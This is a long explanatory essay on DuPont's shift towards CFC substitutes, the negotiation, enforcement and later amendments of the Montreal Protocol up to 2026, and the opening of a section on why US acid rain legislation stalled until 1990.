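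Accounts of what this research cost differ. The political scientist Falkner writes in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that DuPont spent some $70 million on substitutes in the second half of the 1970s. But in September 1987 a company spokeswoman put the spending so far at $15 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. On either figure, DuPont put much more into the work after the treaty, committing more than $30 million in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989. But it had already revived the programme in 1986, so the treaty did not start this second round of research.

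### The change of position in 1986

By the mid-1980s, growing sales of refrigerators, car air conditioners and foams had more than replaced the lost aerosol sales. Emissions were rising again, and models predicted serious harm if they kept rising. This made new American rules more likely.

DuPont helped set up the industry's lobbying group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist the EPA's 1980 proposal to regulate CFCs. In September 1986 the Alliance accepted international limits. DuPont waited for that announcement before making its own.

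In a statement circulated on 26 September 1986 by Joseph Glas, the head of its Freon division, DuPont still maintained that current emissions posed no immediate danger. But because nobody could specify a safe rate of growth, it called a worldwide limit on emissions "prudent" and supported a protocol to the Vienna Convention. It also acknowledged that neither the market nor regulation had given companies a reason to sell substitutes. DuPont believed that, with the right incentives, producers could introduce them in volume in about five years, the time needed to test their toxicity, build factories and adapt equipment.

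DuPont endorsed a cap while EPA officials were calling for an immediate 85% cut in production. The day after governments adopted the protocol, DuPont's spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times that cuts were unnecessary because there was "no imminent hazard to humans or the environment". The company still supported the treaty because, according to Maxwell and Briscoe, it preferred a compromise that also bound its foreign competitors over a faster domestic phase-out.

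Even so, Maxwell and Briscoe regard DuPont's decision to support international regulation as the critical moment in the controversy. A cap would affect decisions well before it forced anyone to use less. A company designing a new line of air conditioners would hesitate to depend on a gas whose supply could not grow, so producers understood that a freeze would start a move to substitutes. Because of the five-year estimate, the industry could also no longer argue that deeper cuts were technically impossible.

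Producers outside the United States were much less willing. The Europeans suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough in substitutes. They reluctantly accepted the case for limits, but only for limits that allowed some growth. Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. Japanese industry also objected. At a UNEP workshop in September 1986, Kurosawa and Imazeki (1986), in *Economy of the reduction measures which have been proposed*, argued on behalf of two trade associations that a cap on production capacity would do the economy far more harm than it was worth. The industry support that came before the treaty was therefore mainly American.

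### How regulation could create a market

The two most common CFCs, CFC-11 and CFC-12, had become low-margin bulk chemicals, and DuPont had to give large customers substantial discounts. The substitutes would be speciality chemicals. Each required advanced engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars of investment, so DuPont could expect few competitors and higher margins. Its revenue could also rise even if it sold a smaller volume. As an illustration, 100 tonnes of a CFC at $1,500 a tonne would bring in $150,000, while 40 tonnes of a substitute at five times the price would bring in $300,000.

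Forecasts of the substitutes' prices varied. Maxwell and Briscoe give five to ten times the price of CFCs, DuPont's spokeswoman said two to five times, and an EPA team of international experts estimated in 1987 that production would cost three to five times as much. At any of these prices, few manufacturers would buy a substitute while they could still get cheap CFCs, so the market for substitutes depended on governments restricting CFCs.

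Consumers, by contrast, would hardly notice the change, because the gas made up so little of an appliance's price. Suppose a $500 refrigerator contains $1 worth of CFC and the substitute costs $10. The refrigerator then costs $9 more to make, under 2% of its price. The real sums were probably smaller. A refrigerator used about eight ounces of CFCs, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Du Pont Does 'The Right Thing' For the Ozone*. That amount cost 30 to 40 cents at the 1987 prices Andersen and colleagues report, $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. CFCs in the insulating foam would add to this.

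Manufacturers worried more about equipment already in use. If a substitute did not work in existing compressors, owners would be unable to refill them once CFCs ran out. Manufacturers therefore wanted to switch gradually, as they introduced new models.

Restrictions could also make CFCs more profitable, since scarcity raises prices. The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* reported in August 1988 that the EPA projected the five American producers could gain about $7 billion from the protocol and the resulting shortages. It also quoted a financial analyst who put DuPont's 1987 CFC profits 50% above those of 1986. Congress later taxed some of the windfall.

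Maxwell and Briscoe call the resulting alliance a coalition of "the green and the greedy". Environmental groups wanted strict rules to protect the ozone layer, and DuPont could profit from rules that moved customers to products it was well placed to make. The alliance was possible because the industry was divided. Small producers, especially those in developing countries, could not afford to develop the new chemicals and stood to lose their business.

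Commercial interest does not fully explain DuPont's change of position, however. The substitutes had needed regulation to sell since the late 1970s, yet DuPont organised opposition to the EPA's proposal in 1980. By 1986 the company expected regulation anyway, and the forecasts of harm from growing emissions had become harder to dispute. CFCs also brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, which limited what it could gain from selling substitutes but made CFCs easier to give up.

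A cruder version of the commercial theory, that DuPont supported a ban because its CFC patents were expiring, doesn't fit the dates well. General Motors had patented the CFC family by about 1930, and those patents would have run out decades before the treaty. DuPont officials also told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had played no part.

### Three weeks in March 1988

In February 1988 three senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs, according to NJIT's timeline. Heckert refused on 4 March. In his letter, which Greenpeace quotes in its critical report *Du Pont*, he reaffirmed the company's 1975 pledge but argued that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions".

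On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere. DuPont's Mac McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. Once the report was public, he and Joe Steed advised the head of the Freon division that restoring the ozone layer would require ending almost all CFC production. Senior managers agreed within days, and DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs as substitutes became available. Glas gave the turn of the century as the target in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*.

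DuPont attributed the decision to science alone, and one official testified to Congress that nobody had discussed its financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe are sceptical, because the company had been moving towards substitutes since 1986 and knew that the panel's findings would lead to tighter rules. DuPont's external affairs chief also warned colleagues that a competitor might announce first and take the credit. Falkner adds that the panel's report did not require any particular policy. DuPont could have defended the treaty's 50% cut as a reasonable precaution, as most companies that used CFCs continued to do.

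In his letter, written 11 days before the panel reported, DuPont's chairman, Heckert, was still publicly refusing to end production. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company had already settled everything in 1986. The new findings therefore probably determined when DuPont acted, and the company's head start on substitutes made the decision affordable.

European producers followed more slowly. Hoechst, the largest German producer, accepted an eventual phase-out in December 1988, after a parliamentary commission called for a 95% cut. In April 1989 it set a target of 1995. CFCs made up only about 0.5% of its turnover, and it was already moving from bulk to speciality chemicals. Falkner argues that Hoechst's decision encouraged the German government to press the rest of the European Community for an early end to CFCs.

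### Did the treaty lead to the inventions?

If companies had already found substitutes in secret, the treaty only gave them a reason to reveal what they had found. Dugoua (2025), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, tested this idea by counting how often patents and scientific articles mentioned 14 candidate substitutes before and after 1987. Twelve came from a 1988 industry report on substitutes, and the other two were candidates for making foam. A chemical can have dozens of names, so Dugoua used a program to collect them all and searched about 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million articles for any of them.

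A rise after 1987 could simply reflect a general boom in chemical research. As a comparison, Dugoua chose other industrial chemicals that American law lists as hazardous air pollutants. The full list includes benzene and formaldehyde. These chemicals have many industrial uses but nothing to do with ozone. From the list she took the 28 chemicals whose counts had followed the most similar trend to the substitutes' before 1987. The effect is the difference between two changes:

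effect = (substitutes after − substitutes before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

From 1988 to 1992, each substitute appeared in about 21 more patents a year than it would have if mentions of both groups had risen by the same amount. That is an increase of almost 400% over the pre-treaty average of 5.4. For articles, the increase was about 13 a year from 1988 to 1995, or over 500% above the earlier average of 2.2.

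This method counts a patent several times if it names several of the molecules, as about 40% did. Dugoua therefore also treated the 14 substitutes as a single group and counted each document once. She compared the group with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other chemicals chosen to track the substitutes' counts up to 1985. This gave smaller increases of about 135% for patents and 180% for articles, or 84 more patents and 49 more articles a year across the whole group.

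Dugoua also looked for signs that companies had made inventions before the treaty but not patented them. Several companies were working on the same molecules, so once the treaty made an unpatented discovery valuable, its owner had good reason to file before a rival did. That should have produced a burst of applications in late 1987. Monthly counts show no burst, and patenting rose gradually over the following years. Of the 566 companies that patented work on the substitutes after 1987, 87% had never done so before.

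The gradual rise is good evidence against a large store of secret inventions, but it cannot rule out a few important ones, because a handful of valuable patents would barely show in a monthly total. Dugoua found that within weeks of the signing, DuPont and Allied, the second-largest American producer, each applied for patents that later inventors cited heavily. This suggests that both had a head start.

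The design also cannot isolate the effect of signing the treaty. As Dugoua explains, her estimates combine the effects of the signature, the ratifications, the tighter limits of 1990 and 1992, and the national laws that implemented them. The comparison does not remove the influence of scientific news either, because the ozone hole and the Trends Panel's findings gave companies a reason to study CFC substitutes but not benzene.

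Dugoua tested whether consumer pressure could instead explain the rise in patents. She identified six substitutes used only in products the public never sees, such as industrial chillers, and found that patents rose sharply for almost all of these too, so a simple consumer effect is unlikely. The test doesn't show how much companies were responding to the treaty itself and how much to a growing expectation that the rules would get stricter.

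### Known molecules and usable products

Many people think substitutes were ready in 1987. Dugoua cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wrote in 2007 that American manufacturers had already started to move to safe alternatives, and a 2002 *New York Times* article that credited the treaty's success largely to the availability of substitutes. In a 1986 statement, DuPont mentioned a number of suitable compounds, which partly supports this view, but it estimated that introducing them would take about five years.

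Both claims can be true because chemists could identify likely substitutes before companies had turned them into products. Chemists knew that a good substitute would need a structure similar to a CFC's but with fewer chlorine atoms. CFC-12 has two chlorine atoms, and replacing one of them with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, which companies already made in large quantities. Some related patents date from the 1930s. Dugoua describes the candidates as "new-to-the-industry" rather than new to the world. Companies still had to find cheap ways to make them, test whether they were poisonous and adapt the machines that would use them.

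HFC-134a, DuPont's main hope for refrigerators and car air conditioners, had reached only this stage. It contains no chlorine, and DuPont's scientists were optimistic about it. But in March 1988 the company expected safety tests to take at least five more years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. Such tests could end a project. Steed told the newspaper that a promising electronics solvent had recently proved highly toxic to laboratory animals.

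Producers then moved faster than they had forecast. Thirteen of them shared the cost of toxicity and environmental tests while continuing to compete over manufacturing methods. Carmakers jointly announced that they would adopt HFC-134a before regulators had approved it. Andersen and colleagues write that this gave producers the confidence to invest well before the treaty required it. DuPont's researchers had filed 20 patents on HFC refrigerants by the end of 1989, and the company's first commercial blends followed in 1991, according to *Still developing environmentally safer refrigerants* in the trade publication ACHR News.

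Other uses needed no such breakthrough. The Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* reported that fifteen makers of foam food containers agreed in April 1988 to stop using the most destructive CFCs by the end of the year. Spray cans still accounted for more than a third of global use of ozone-depleting substances, weighted by the harm the substances did, and Europe could copy the American change in spray cans. Recycling and simple repairs to leaking equipment could reduce use further. The first cuts were therefore cheap, and the cost rose steeply as countries approached a complete phase-out. In 1987 industry could expect to achieve the treaty's 50% cut with known methods and some further research, but nobody had replacements for every use.

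Dugoua concludes that the modest first treaty made the later, stricter versions easier to accept. Some economic models of treaties assume that the cost of cuts stays the same over time, and predict that governments agree to cuts only when they are cheap. But if companies learn by making the first cuts, the next ones become cheaper, and governments can agree to limits they would have refused a few years earlier.

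### How far did DuPont control the outcome?

Falkner thinks this account gives governments too much credit and companies too little. He argues that the main question in negotiations after 1987 was how quickly industry could replace CFCs, which depended on knowledge and factories that only companies had. He calls this "technological power", meaning firms' control over which inventions they develop and bring to market. When DuPont and then Hoechst promised to stop making CFCs, governments began to see a complete phase-out as practical. Industry experts also sat on the UNEP panel that advised governments on what was feasible. In 1989 the panel concluded that countries could cut their use of the five main CFCs by over 95% by 2000.

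Producers used the same influence to protect their new products, including HCFCs. These chemicals still deplete ozone to some extent, and environmental groups wanted an early end to them. DuPont and others replied that nobody would invest in a chemical that governments were about to ban. In 1990 governments set only a voluntary end date of 2040 at the latest, and in 1992 the United States and France secured an exception until 2030 for air conditioning in large buildings.

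But DuPont could not make its customers buy what it planned to sell. The most profitable part of its remaining CFC business was CFC-113, a solvent used mainly by electronics companies to clean circuit boards. These companies had insisted that they could not do without it, and the US military required CFC cleaning in its contracts. In 1988 the American telephone company AT&T announced an alternative based on a natural product. Other companies switched to water-based cleaning or redesigned the process so that boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 tonnes in 1992. One environmental manager told Maxwell and Briscoe that his industry preferred "moving at our own pace" to waiting for DuPont's replacement.

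The table shows the main replacements in several of these markets, drawn from Falkner and from Andersen and colleagues.

| Use of CFCs | What mainly replaced them | Did the producers' new chemicals win? |
|---|---|---|
| Spray cans, United States, 1970s | Hydrocarbons, pumps, roll-on sticks | No |
| Spray cans, Europe, after 1987 | Hydrocarbons | No |
| Cleaning of electronics | Water-based cleaning, processes without cleaning | No |
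| Household refrigerators, Germany | Hydrocarbons | No |
| Household refrigerators, United States | HFC-134a, with HCFCs in the foam | Yes |
| Car air conditioning | HFC-134a | Yes |

The German case began in 1992, when Greenpeace persuaded DKK Scharfenstein, a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer, to build ten refrigerators cooled by hydrocarbons. Larger manufacturers first campaigned against the design, called Greenfreeze, and then adopted it. By 1996 hydrocarbon systems had 90% of the German household market, a serious setback for Hoechst, which had invested in HFCs. In the United States, safety rules kept hydrocarbon refrigerators off the market, and manufacturers did not want to reverse their choice of HFC-134a.

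DuPont kept the most influence in refrigeration and air conditioning, where customers already relied on it. These customers were also among the slowest to change. Their use of ozone-depleting substances rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 tonnes in 1990, while other sectors were cutting back. When DuPont planned to stop making CFCs in 1994, American carmakers warned that owners of 140 million cars would face higher repair bills, and the US government asked the company to keep making them for another year.

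The coalition with environmental groups was also temporary. After DuPont committed to a phase-out, the groups campaigned against its HCFCs. The company had hoped to meet as much as 40% of future CFC demand with these chemicals, but in 1990 Congress limited their use and provided for an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used of them. Andersen and colleagues estimate that by 2017 only about 15% of the applications that had once used ozone-depleting substances had switched to other fluorinated chemicals.

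## Why did governments sign the Montreal Protocol, and why has it held?

The United States pushed hardest for deep cuts in CFCs, and its officials expected very large health benefits at a small cost. Many other governments had less to gain or more to lose, but they joined anyway and have mostly kept to the rules. The treaty penalised countries that stayed outside, gave poorer members extra time and, later, money, and let members tighten the limits as the evidence and the substitutes improved.

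### The dispute inside the Reagan administration

American policy on ozone was unsteady for years. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, reports that in 1982 members of the US delegation to the early talks said they would not have banned CFC spray cans had they known in 1977 what they knew by then. In 1983 the government changed course and asked other countries to copy the ban. American companies had already stopped using CFCs in spray cans, so almost all the new costs would have fallen on foreigners. European governments refused, and the talks stalled.

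When negotiations became serious in December 1986, the United States sought strict controls on ozone-depleting chemicals, including an eventual cut of about 95%. Some officials in Washington agreed with industry that a freeze might be justified but cuts were not. The Office of Management and Budget, which reviews regulations for the president, was sceptical of strict controls, while the EPA favoured them. In 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 to urge Reagan to keep to the "original position" of an immediate freeze, an automatic cut of at least 50% and the virtual elimination of the chemicals. The resolution had no legal force, but it gave Reagan reason to expect that a strong treaty would win the two-thirds Senate vote it needed.

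The dispute ended after a cost-benefit study by the Council of Economic Advisers, the president's own economists. The Council concluded that preventing future skin cancer deaths was worth far more than controls would cost, whether it used industry's cost estimate or the EPA's. Benedick, quoted by Sunstein, called the study "a major break".

### What the studies counted

The EPA's own analysis pointed the same way. It compared the treaty with a case in which the United States applied the same limits and nobody else did. The amounts are in billions of 1985 dollars:

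| | Montreal Protocol | United States acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs to the United States | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 3,554 | 1,352 |

The benefits came from avoided illness. Without controls, the EPA projected more than five million skin cancer deaths and 25 million cataract cases by 2165. Halving CFC use would reduce the deaths to about 200,000 and the cataract cases to about two million.

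The EPA estimated that the benefits would be 170 times the costs under the treaty and 65 times the costs if the United States acted alone. Even if it had overstated the benefits fiftyfold, they would still have exceeded the costs in both cases.

But the totals depended heavily on the distant future. Sunstein's rougher estimate for the whole world, based on a 1997 Canadian study, runs to 2060 and includes only 333,500 avoided skin cancer deaths. This suggests most of the deaths in the EPA's projection would have come later. Economists usually discount such distant benefits. At 2% a year, a $1,000 benefit a century from now is worth about $138 today, but at 5% it is worth less than $8. The American analysts chose a relatively low rate, which Sunstein concedes may imply some altruism towards future generations.

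The treaty's benefits still exceed its costs in the global estimate, though by a smaller margin. The estimate puts the benefits, which include less damage to fisheries, crops and materials, at about $1,130 billion and the costs at $235 billion.

### Would the United States have gained by acting alone?

Sunstein draws his main argument from the second column of the EPA's figures, where the United States gains $1,352 billion by cutting CFCs even if every other country does nothing. On these figures, the United States was not in a prisoner's dilemma, which scholars often use to explain treaties. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does best by not acting, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone acted. A binding agreement lets them escape it.

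The forecasts of ozone loss show why it still wanted a treaty:

| Year | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

If the United States had acted alone, it would mostly have delayed the damage. Its cuts would have made almost no difference by 2100, because other countries, especially developing ones, would have produced most of the emissions. (The projected 50% loss is based on decades of growth in emissions, while the 1985 assessment's much lower forecasts were based on constant emissions.) A treaty would bring the United States 2.6 times the benefits of acting alone, for the same $21 billion.

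Other countries' calculations were less clear. European governments wanted only a freeze, and some countries would probably make large cuts only if others did. Sunstein suggests that countries with mostly dark-skinned populations had less to gain, since skin cancer from ultraviolet light mainly threatens people with light skin. American producers also had more reason to develop substitutes if they could sell them worldwide.

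Sunstein goes too far when he writes that the United States had essentially complied before the treaty existed and that there was "no incentive to defect". The treaty measured cuts from 1986, so the switch away from CFC spray cans in the 1970s did not count towards them, and American use had been growing again. A country with large CFC exports, such as Britain, could also profit by continuing to sell while others cut back. His narrower claim, that the United States did not face a prisoner's dilemma, holds up better. In a prisoner's dilemma a country loses by acting alone, and on the EPA's figures the United States would have gained by doing so.

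### Did cost-benefit analysis decide the matter?

Grundmann, the sociologist who doubts that scientific consensus produced the treaty, also rejects Sunstein's account of the American decision. In 2012 Sunstein wrote in the *New York Times* that Reagan was an "environmentalist hero" on ozone, and presented the treaty as a success for cost-benefit analysis. Grundmann replied that the treaty came about despite Reagan, and that a coalition of atmospheric scientists and officials at the EPA, NASA, NOAA, UNEP and the State Department had advanced the ambitious plan against White House resistance. He also points to American producers' rivalry with European ones, and to the Greens' entry into the German parliament, which he says led the European Community to give up its resistance.

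Grundmann and Sunstein both rely on Benedick's book *Ozone Diplomacy*, Grundmann for its account of the coalition of officials and Sunstein for its praise of the Council's study. They can both be partly right because of the order of events. The Senate was already defending an "original position" when it voted, so American negotiators had proposed deep cuts before the Council's economists helped to settle the argument in Washington. The economists' study therefore helps to explain why opponents failed to get the proposal withdrawn, but not why the United States made it.

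Some of Sunstein's own sources support Grundmann on this point. Edward Parson, whom Sunstein quotes on the negotiations, thinks the most important factor was a group of activist American officials who held an extreme position through months of opposition. The economist James Hammitt thinks that even a comparison without numbers would have justified regulation. If so, the exact figures mattered less than the general belief that controls would be cheap. DuPont's optimism about substitutes in 1986 had strengthened that belief.

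### The compromise with Europe

Delegates from more than sixty countries, over half of them developing, met in Montreal on 8 September 1987. The European Community, led by France, Italy and Britain, had argued for waiting until more was known. Benedick recalls that company executives often served on official European delegations, and that his team once found a Community negotiating instruction written on the letterhead of Atochem, the French producer. Canada, New Zealand, Finland and Norway sided with the United States, arguing that delay would make later measures even more expensive because some CFCs last a century or more.

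The 50% cut was a compromise between the American proposal of a 95% cut and the European proposal of a freeze. It also had some scientific support, since the models of the time predicted very little ozone loss at that level. By Grundmann's account, Britain was outmanoeuvred within the Community and accepted the result only later. By 1990 the Community was asking for a timetable to end CFC production, and ICI, the British producer, had realised it could make money from substitutes.

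### How trade restrictions made it costly to stay out

A country outside the treaty would still have benefited from other countries' cuts. It might also have attracted CFC manufacturers trying to escape the limits, a problem economists call leakage. DuPont warned of this and argued that an agreement should cover as many countries as possible.

The treaty restricted trade with non-members. Members had to ban imports of CFCs and halons from these countries. They also had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, and stop importing those from non-members. They had to consider doing the same for goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards. From 1993, a member could no longer subtract exports to non-members when calculating its own consumption, so CFCs sold to them counted towards its limit. A non-member could be exempted from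 the import restrictions if it showed that it was meeting the treaty's limits.

The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* that banning imports from non-members changes the choice each country faces. Suppose a country would pay $20 million to comply with the treaty and earns $50 million a year from refrigerator exports, spread evenly over 100 trading partners. If ten partners have joined, it would lose only $5 million by staying out, so it has little reason to join. If sixty have joined, it would lose $30 million and does better to join. The tipping point is forty partners, where the lost exports equal the cost of complying, and beyond it each new member gives the remaining countries more reason to follow. The threat is also believable, because the bans protect members' own companies from competitors who face no limits.

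Ulrich Wagner, another economist, models treaty ratification as a game of timing in which each country that joins can make the others more or less eager to follow. The others wait longer if they mainly enjoy the cleaner atmosphere for free, but join sooner if they mainly lose trade. Trade restrictions strengthen this incentive to join.

These restrictions apply to countries outside the treaty. The parties adopted a separate procedure for members that break the rules. It tends to begin with assistance and can end with the loss of treaty privileges, including trade.

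### Extra time and money for developing countries

Trade restrictions were a weaker threat to countries with huge domestic markets. India and China did not sign in 1987. An Indian diplomat told Benedick, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." Both countries pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had been responsible for over 90% of CFCs.

The industrial countries could not leave developing countries out of the treaty. Developing countries used few CFCs in 1987, but their demand was rising, and production could easily have moved there. The original treaty gave them a ten-year grace period, which allowed them to increase their use for a time and cut it later. Sunstein notes that critics found these provisions vague and thought they put off the hard questions.

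In London in 1990, governments added the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay poorer countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. They planned to spend up to $240 million over the first three years, $80 million of which depended on China and India joining. (Sunstein gives an initial figure of $400 million.) China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both had held out when the only inducements were the trade restrictions and the grace period, which suggests the money persuaded them to join.

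### A treaty designed for revision

The Montreal Protocol set up panels of independent experts to review the science, the environmental effects, the available technology and the costs. According to Benedick, thousands of scientists and industry specialists from dozens of countries have taken part. He considers the panels central to the treaty's success because they gave negotiators a shared basis for each new set of controls.

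Governments could act on the panels' findings in two ways. They could "adjust" the limits on chemicals already covered by the treaty, for example to speed up a phase-out. If they failed to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority was enough, provided that it represented at least half of the members' consumption. An adjustment takes effect about six months after formal notification and binds every member, including those that voted against it, without new ratification. To add a new chemical, governments need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

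They used both routes repeatedly. The list of controlled chemicals grew from eight to more than 90. The most important changes were these:

| Meeting | Changes to existing limits | Additions |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | Industrial countries to end CFC production by 2000 | Carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform and more CFCs; the Multilateral Fund |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | CFC deadline moved to 1996, halon deadline to 1994 | HCFCs and the pesticide methyl bromide |
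| Kigali, 2016 | | HFCs |

The Kigali Amendment limits HFCs, which the Montreal Protocol had encouraged companies to use in place of CFCs. HFCs spare the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* (2026) estimates that they cancelled about a tenth of the climate benefit of giving up CFCs. Under the amendment, industrial countries must cut HFCs by 85% by the mid-2030s, and developing countries follow into the 2040s. As in 1987, some companies supported the new limits because they were already developing replacements.

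By November 2026, 176 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Almost all parties have met their first targets, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing from the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. The 2022 scientific assessment estimated that the amendment would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

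### The unexplained CFC-11

Countries report their own production and trade under the treaty, so a government may miss or conceal illegal production. Measurements of the air provide an independent check. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that atmospheric CFC-11 was falling much more slowly than expected. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, after 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Leaks from old foam and refrigerators could not easily explain the rise, so the researchers suspected new, unreported production.

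The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted to using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used wind models and readings from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese authorities stepped up inspections and closed illegal plants. By 2019 global emissions were about 18,000 tonnes a year below their recent average, and those from eastern China had returned to their level before the rise.

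The treaty's members dealt with the worst known breach of the CFC ban within a few years of its discovery. But the emissions had gone on for about five years before anyone published evidence of them, and nobody has traced all of the increase to its sources. The stations in South Korea and Japan happened to lie downwind of eastern China, and many other industrial regions have no such stations nearby.

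There is now a similar discrepancy between atmospheric measurements of HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, and the emissions countries report. When the parties met in Kigali in November 2026, they asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily, according to the Ozone Secretariat. They could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations, many of which would have been in the Global South. The WMO has warned that scientists are losing the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

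### The ozone layer today

Countries have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Secretariat. The atmosphere is responding slowly because these chemicals last so long. Since about 2000, their concentration over Antarctica has fallen a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. If current policies continue, the 2022 assessment projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

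The hole still varies a good deal from year to year. The WMO reports that the ozone deficit over Antarctica peaked at 36.7 million tonnes in 2025, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, reaching 10.5 million square miles (27 million square kilometres) on 18 September, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat ranks it seventh by area since satellite monitoring began in 1979. Scientists attribute its size mainly to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica. Ozone levels inside the hole were higher than in the worst years of the early 2000s, so its size is compatible with a slow recovery.

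The next full scientific assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), which already lists an executive summary. The treaty's limits do not cover ozone-depleting chemicals used as feedstock, the raw material for other products, and it is unclear how much escapes from the factories that use them. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a warning from researchers that these emissions, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

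### The United States and the treaty now

The United States remains a party to the Montreal Protocol and the Kigali Amendment. President Trump signed the domestic law on HFCs in 2020, and the Senate approved the amendment by a wide margin in 2022. In January 2026 his administration announced that it intended to leave the UN climate convention, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*. By April the administration had not begun to withdraw from Kigali, according to *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking*. In October, *10 Years After Kigali* (Kaur, Doniger and colleagues, 2026) still listed the United States as having ratified the amendment.

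But American support has weakened in practice. Congress has halted payments to the Multilateral Fund, which historically received a quarter of its money from the United States. The EPA has reduced border enforcement, and in April observers expected it to propose delaying some HFC rules, possibly by up to a decade.

The Fund is also short of money. The treaty's technology and economics panel estimated that the Fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica. Governments agreed on $695 million, of which $360 million is new and the rest is unspent money from earlier years. That is little more than half of the panel's lowest estimate, though the Secretariat calls it adequate. If the shortfall slows work in developing countries, it will weaken the part of the bargain that helped bring China and India into the treaty.

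Many American manufacturers still want the country to comply. The US Chamber of Commerce and the main trade association for air conditioning have supported the HFC law, and companies worry about losing access to foreign markets if the United States falls too far behind.

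## Why did acid rain legislation stall for a decade and then pass in 1990?

By the early 1980s, most scientists who studied acid rain agreed that sulfur from power plants was making lakes more acidic, but Congress passed no law to cut it until 1990. Most of the cost would fall on the Midwest and Appalachia, while much of the benefit would go to the Northeast and Canada. Producers of high-sulfur coal, and the utilities that burned it, had little reason to want limits because they had no substitute to sell, as DuPont did with its new refrigerants. The deadlock broke after a president and a Senate leader who both wanted a law took office in January 1989, a far bigger change than any in the science since the early 1980s.

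### How scientists traced the acid

In 1963 the ecologist Gene Likens and his colleagues began analysing rain at Hubbard Brook, an experimental forest in New Hampshire. Their first samples were about 100 times more acidic than they expected, and they did not know why. A few years later Likens shared a night train from Stockholm to Oslo with Svante Odén, a Swedish scientist who had recently discovered acid rain in Scandinavia. Odén believed the acid came from more industrialised parts of Europe. The conversation helped Likens make sense of the New England rain, according to the Science History Institute's podcast *Whatever Happened to Acid Rain* (2018), for which he gave interviews.

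Likens also needed to know how acidic rain is without pollution. His team collected samples in places such as southern Chile and an island in the middle of the Indian Ocean, and arrived at a natural pH of about 5.1. Each one-point drop in pH means ten times as much acid. In the early 1980s rain in the Northeast had a yearly average pH of 4.0 to 4.6, which is roughly 3 to 13 times as acidic as the natural level. A single sample could be much more acidic than that average. In 1978 ABC News reported a reading of 3.3 from a summit in the Adirondacks, about 60 times the natural level.

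In 1974 Likens and his colleague Herbert Bormann reported in *Science* that acid rain had been falling on the Northeast for about 20 years. They blamed tall smokestacks hundreds of miles away in the Midwest. The *New York Times* put the story on its front page.

Earlier clean air policy was partly responsible for the tall stacks. The Clean Air Act of 1970 led to limits on the concentration of sulfur dioxide in local air, and some states met them by making power plants build taller stacks. Joskow and Schmalensee (1998), in *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy*, explain that taller stacks keep the gas in the air longer, so more of it turns into acid, which falls farther away.

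Utilities funded their own research. Likens recalls that their trade association, the Edison Electric Institute, offered $400,000 to anyone who could discredit his work. The historian Rachel Rothschild told the Science History Institute that industry scientists searched the Adirondacks for another explanation, such as logging, but didn't find one. She says they then exaggerated the uncertainty.

### What scientists agreed on and what they disputed

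The coal industry conceded early that the rain was acidic. In a television debate in May 1980, the interviewer asked William Poundstone, an executive at Consolidated Coal, whether the acid had serious effects when it reached the ground. "I have not said that," he replied. "I have said the rain is acid." From then on, the dispute was about what caused the acidity and how much harm it did.

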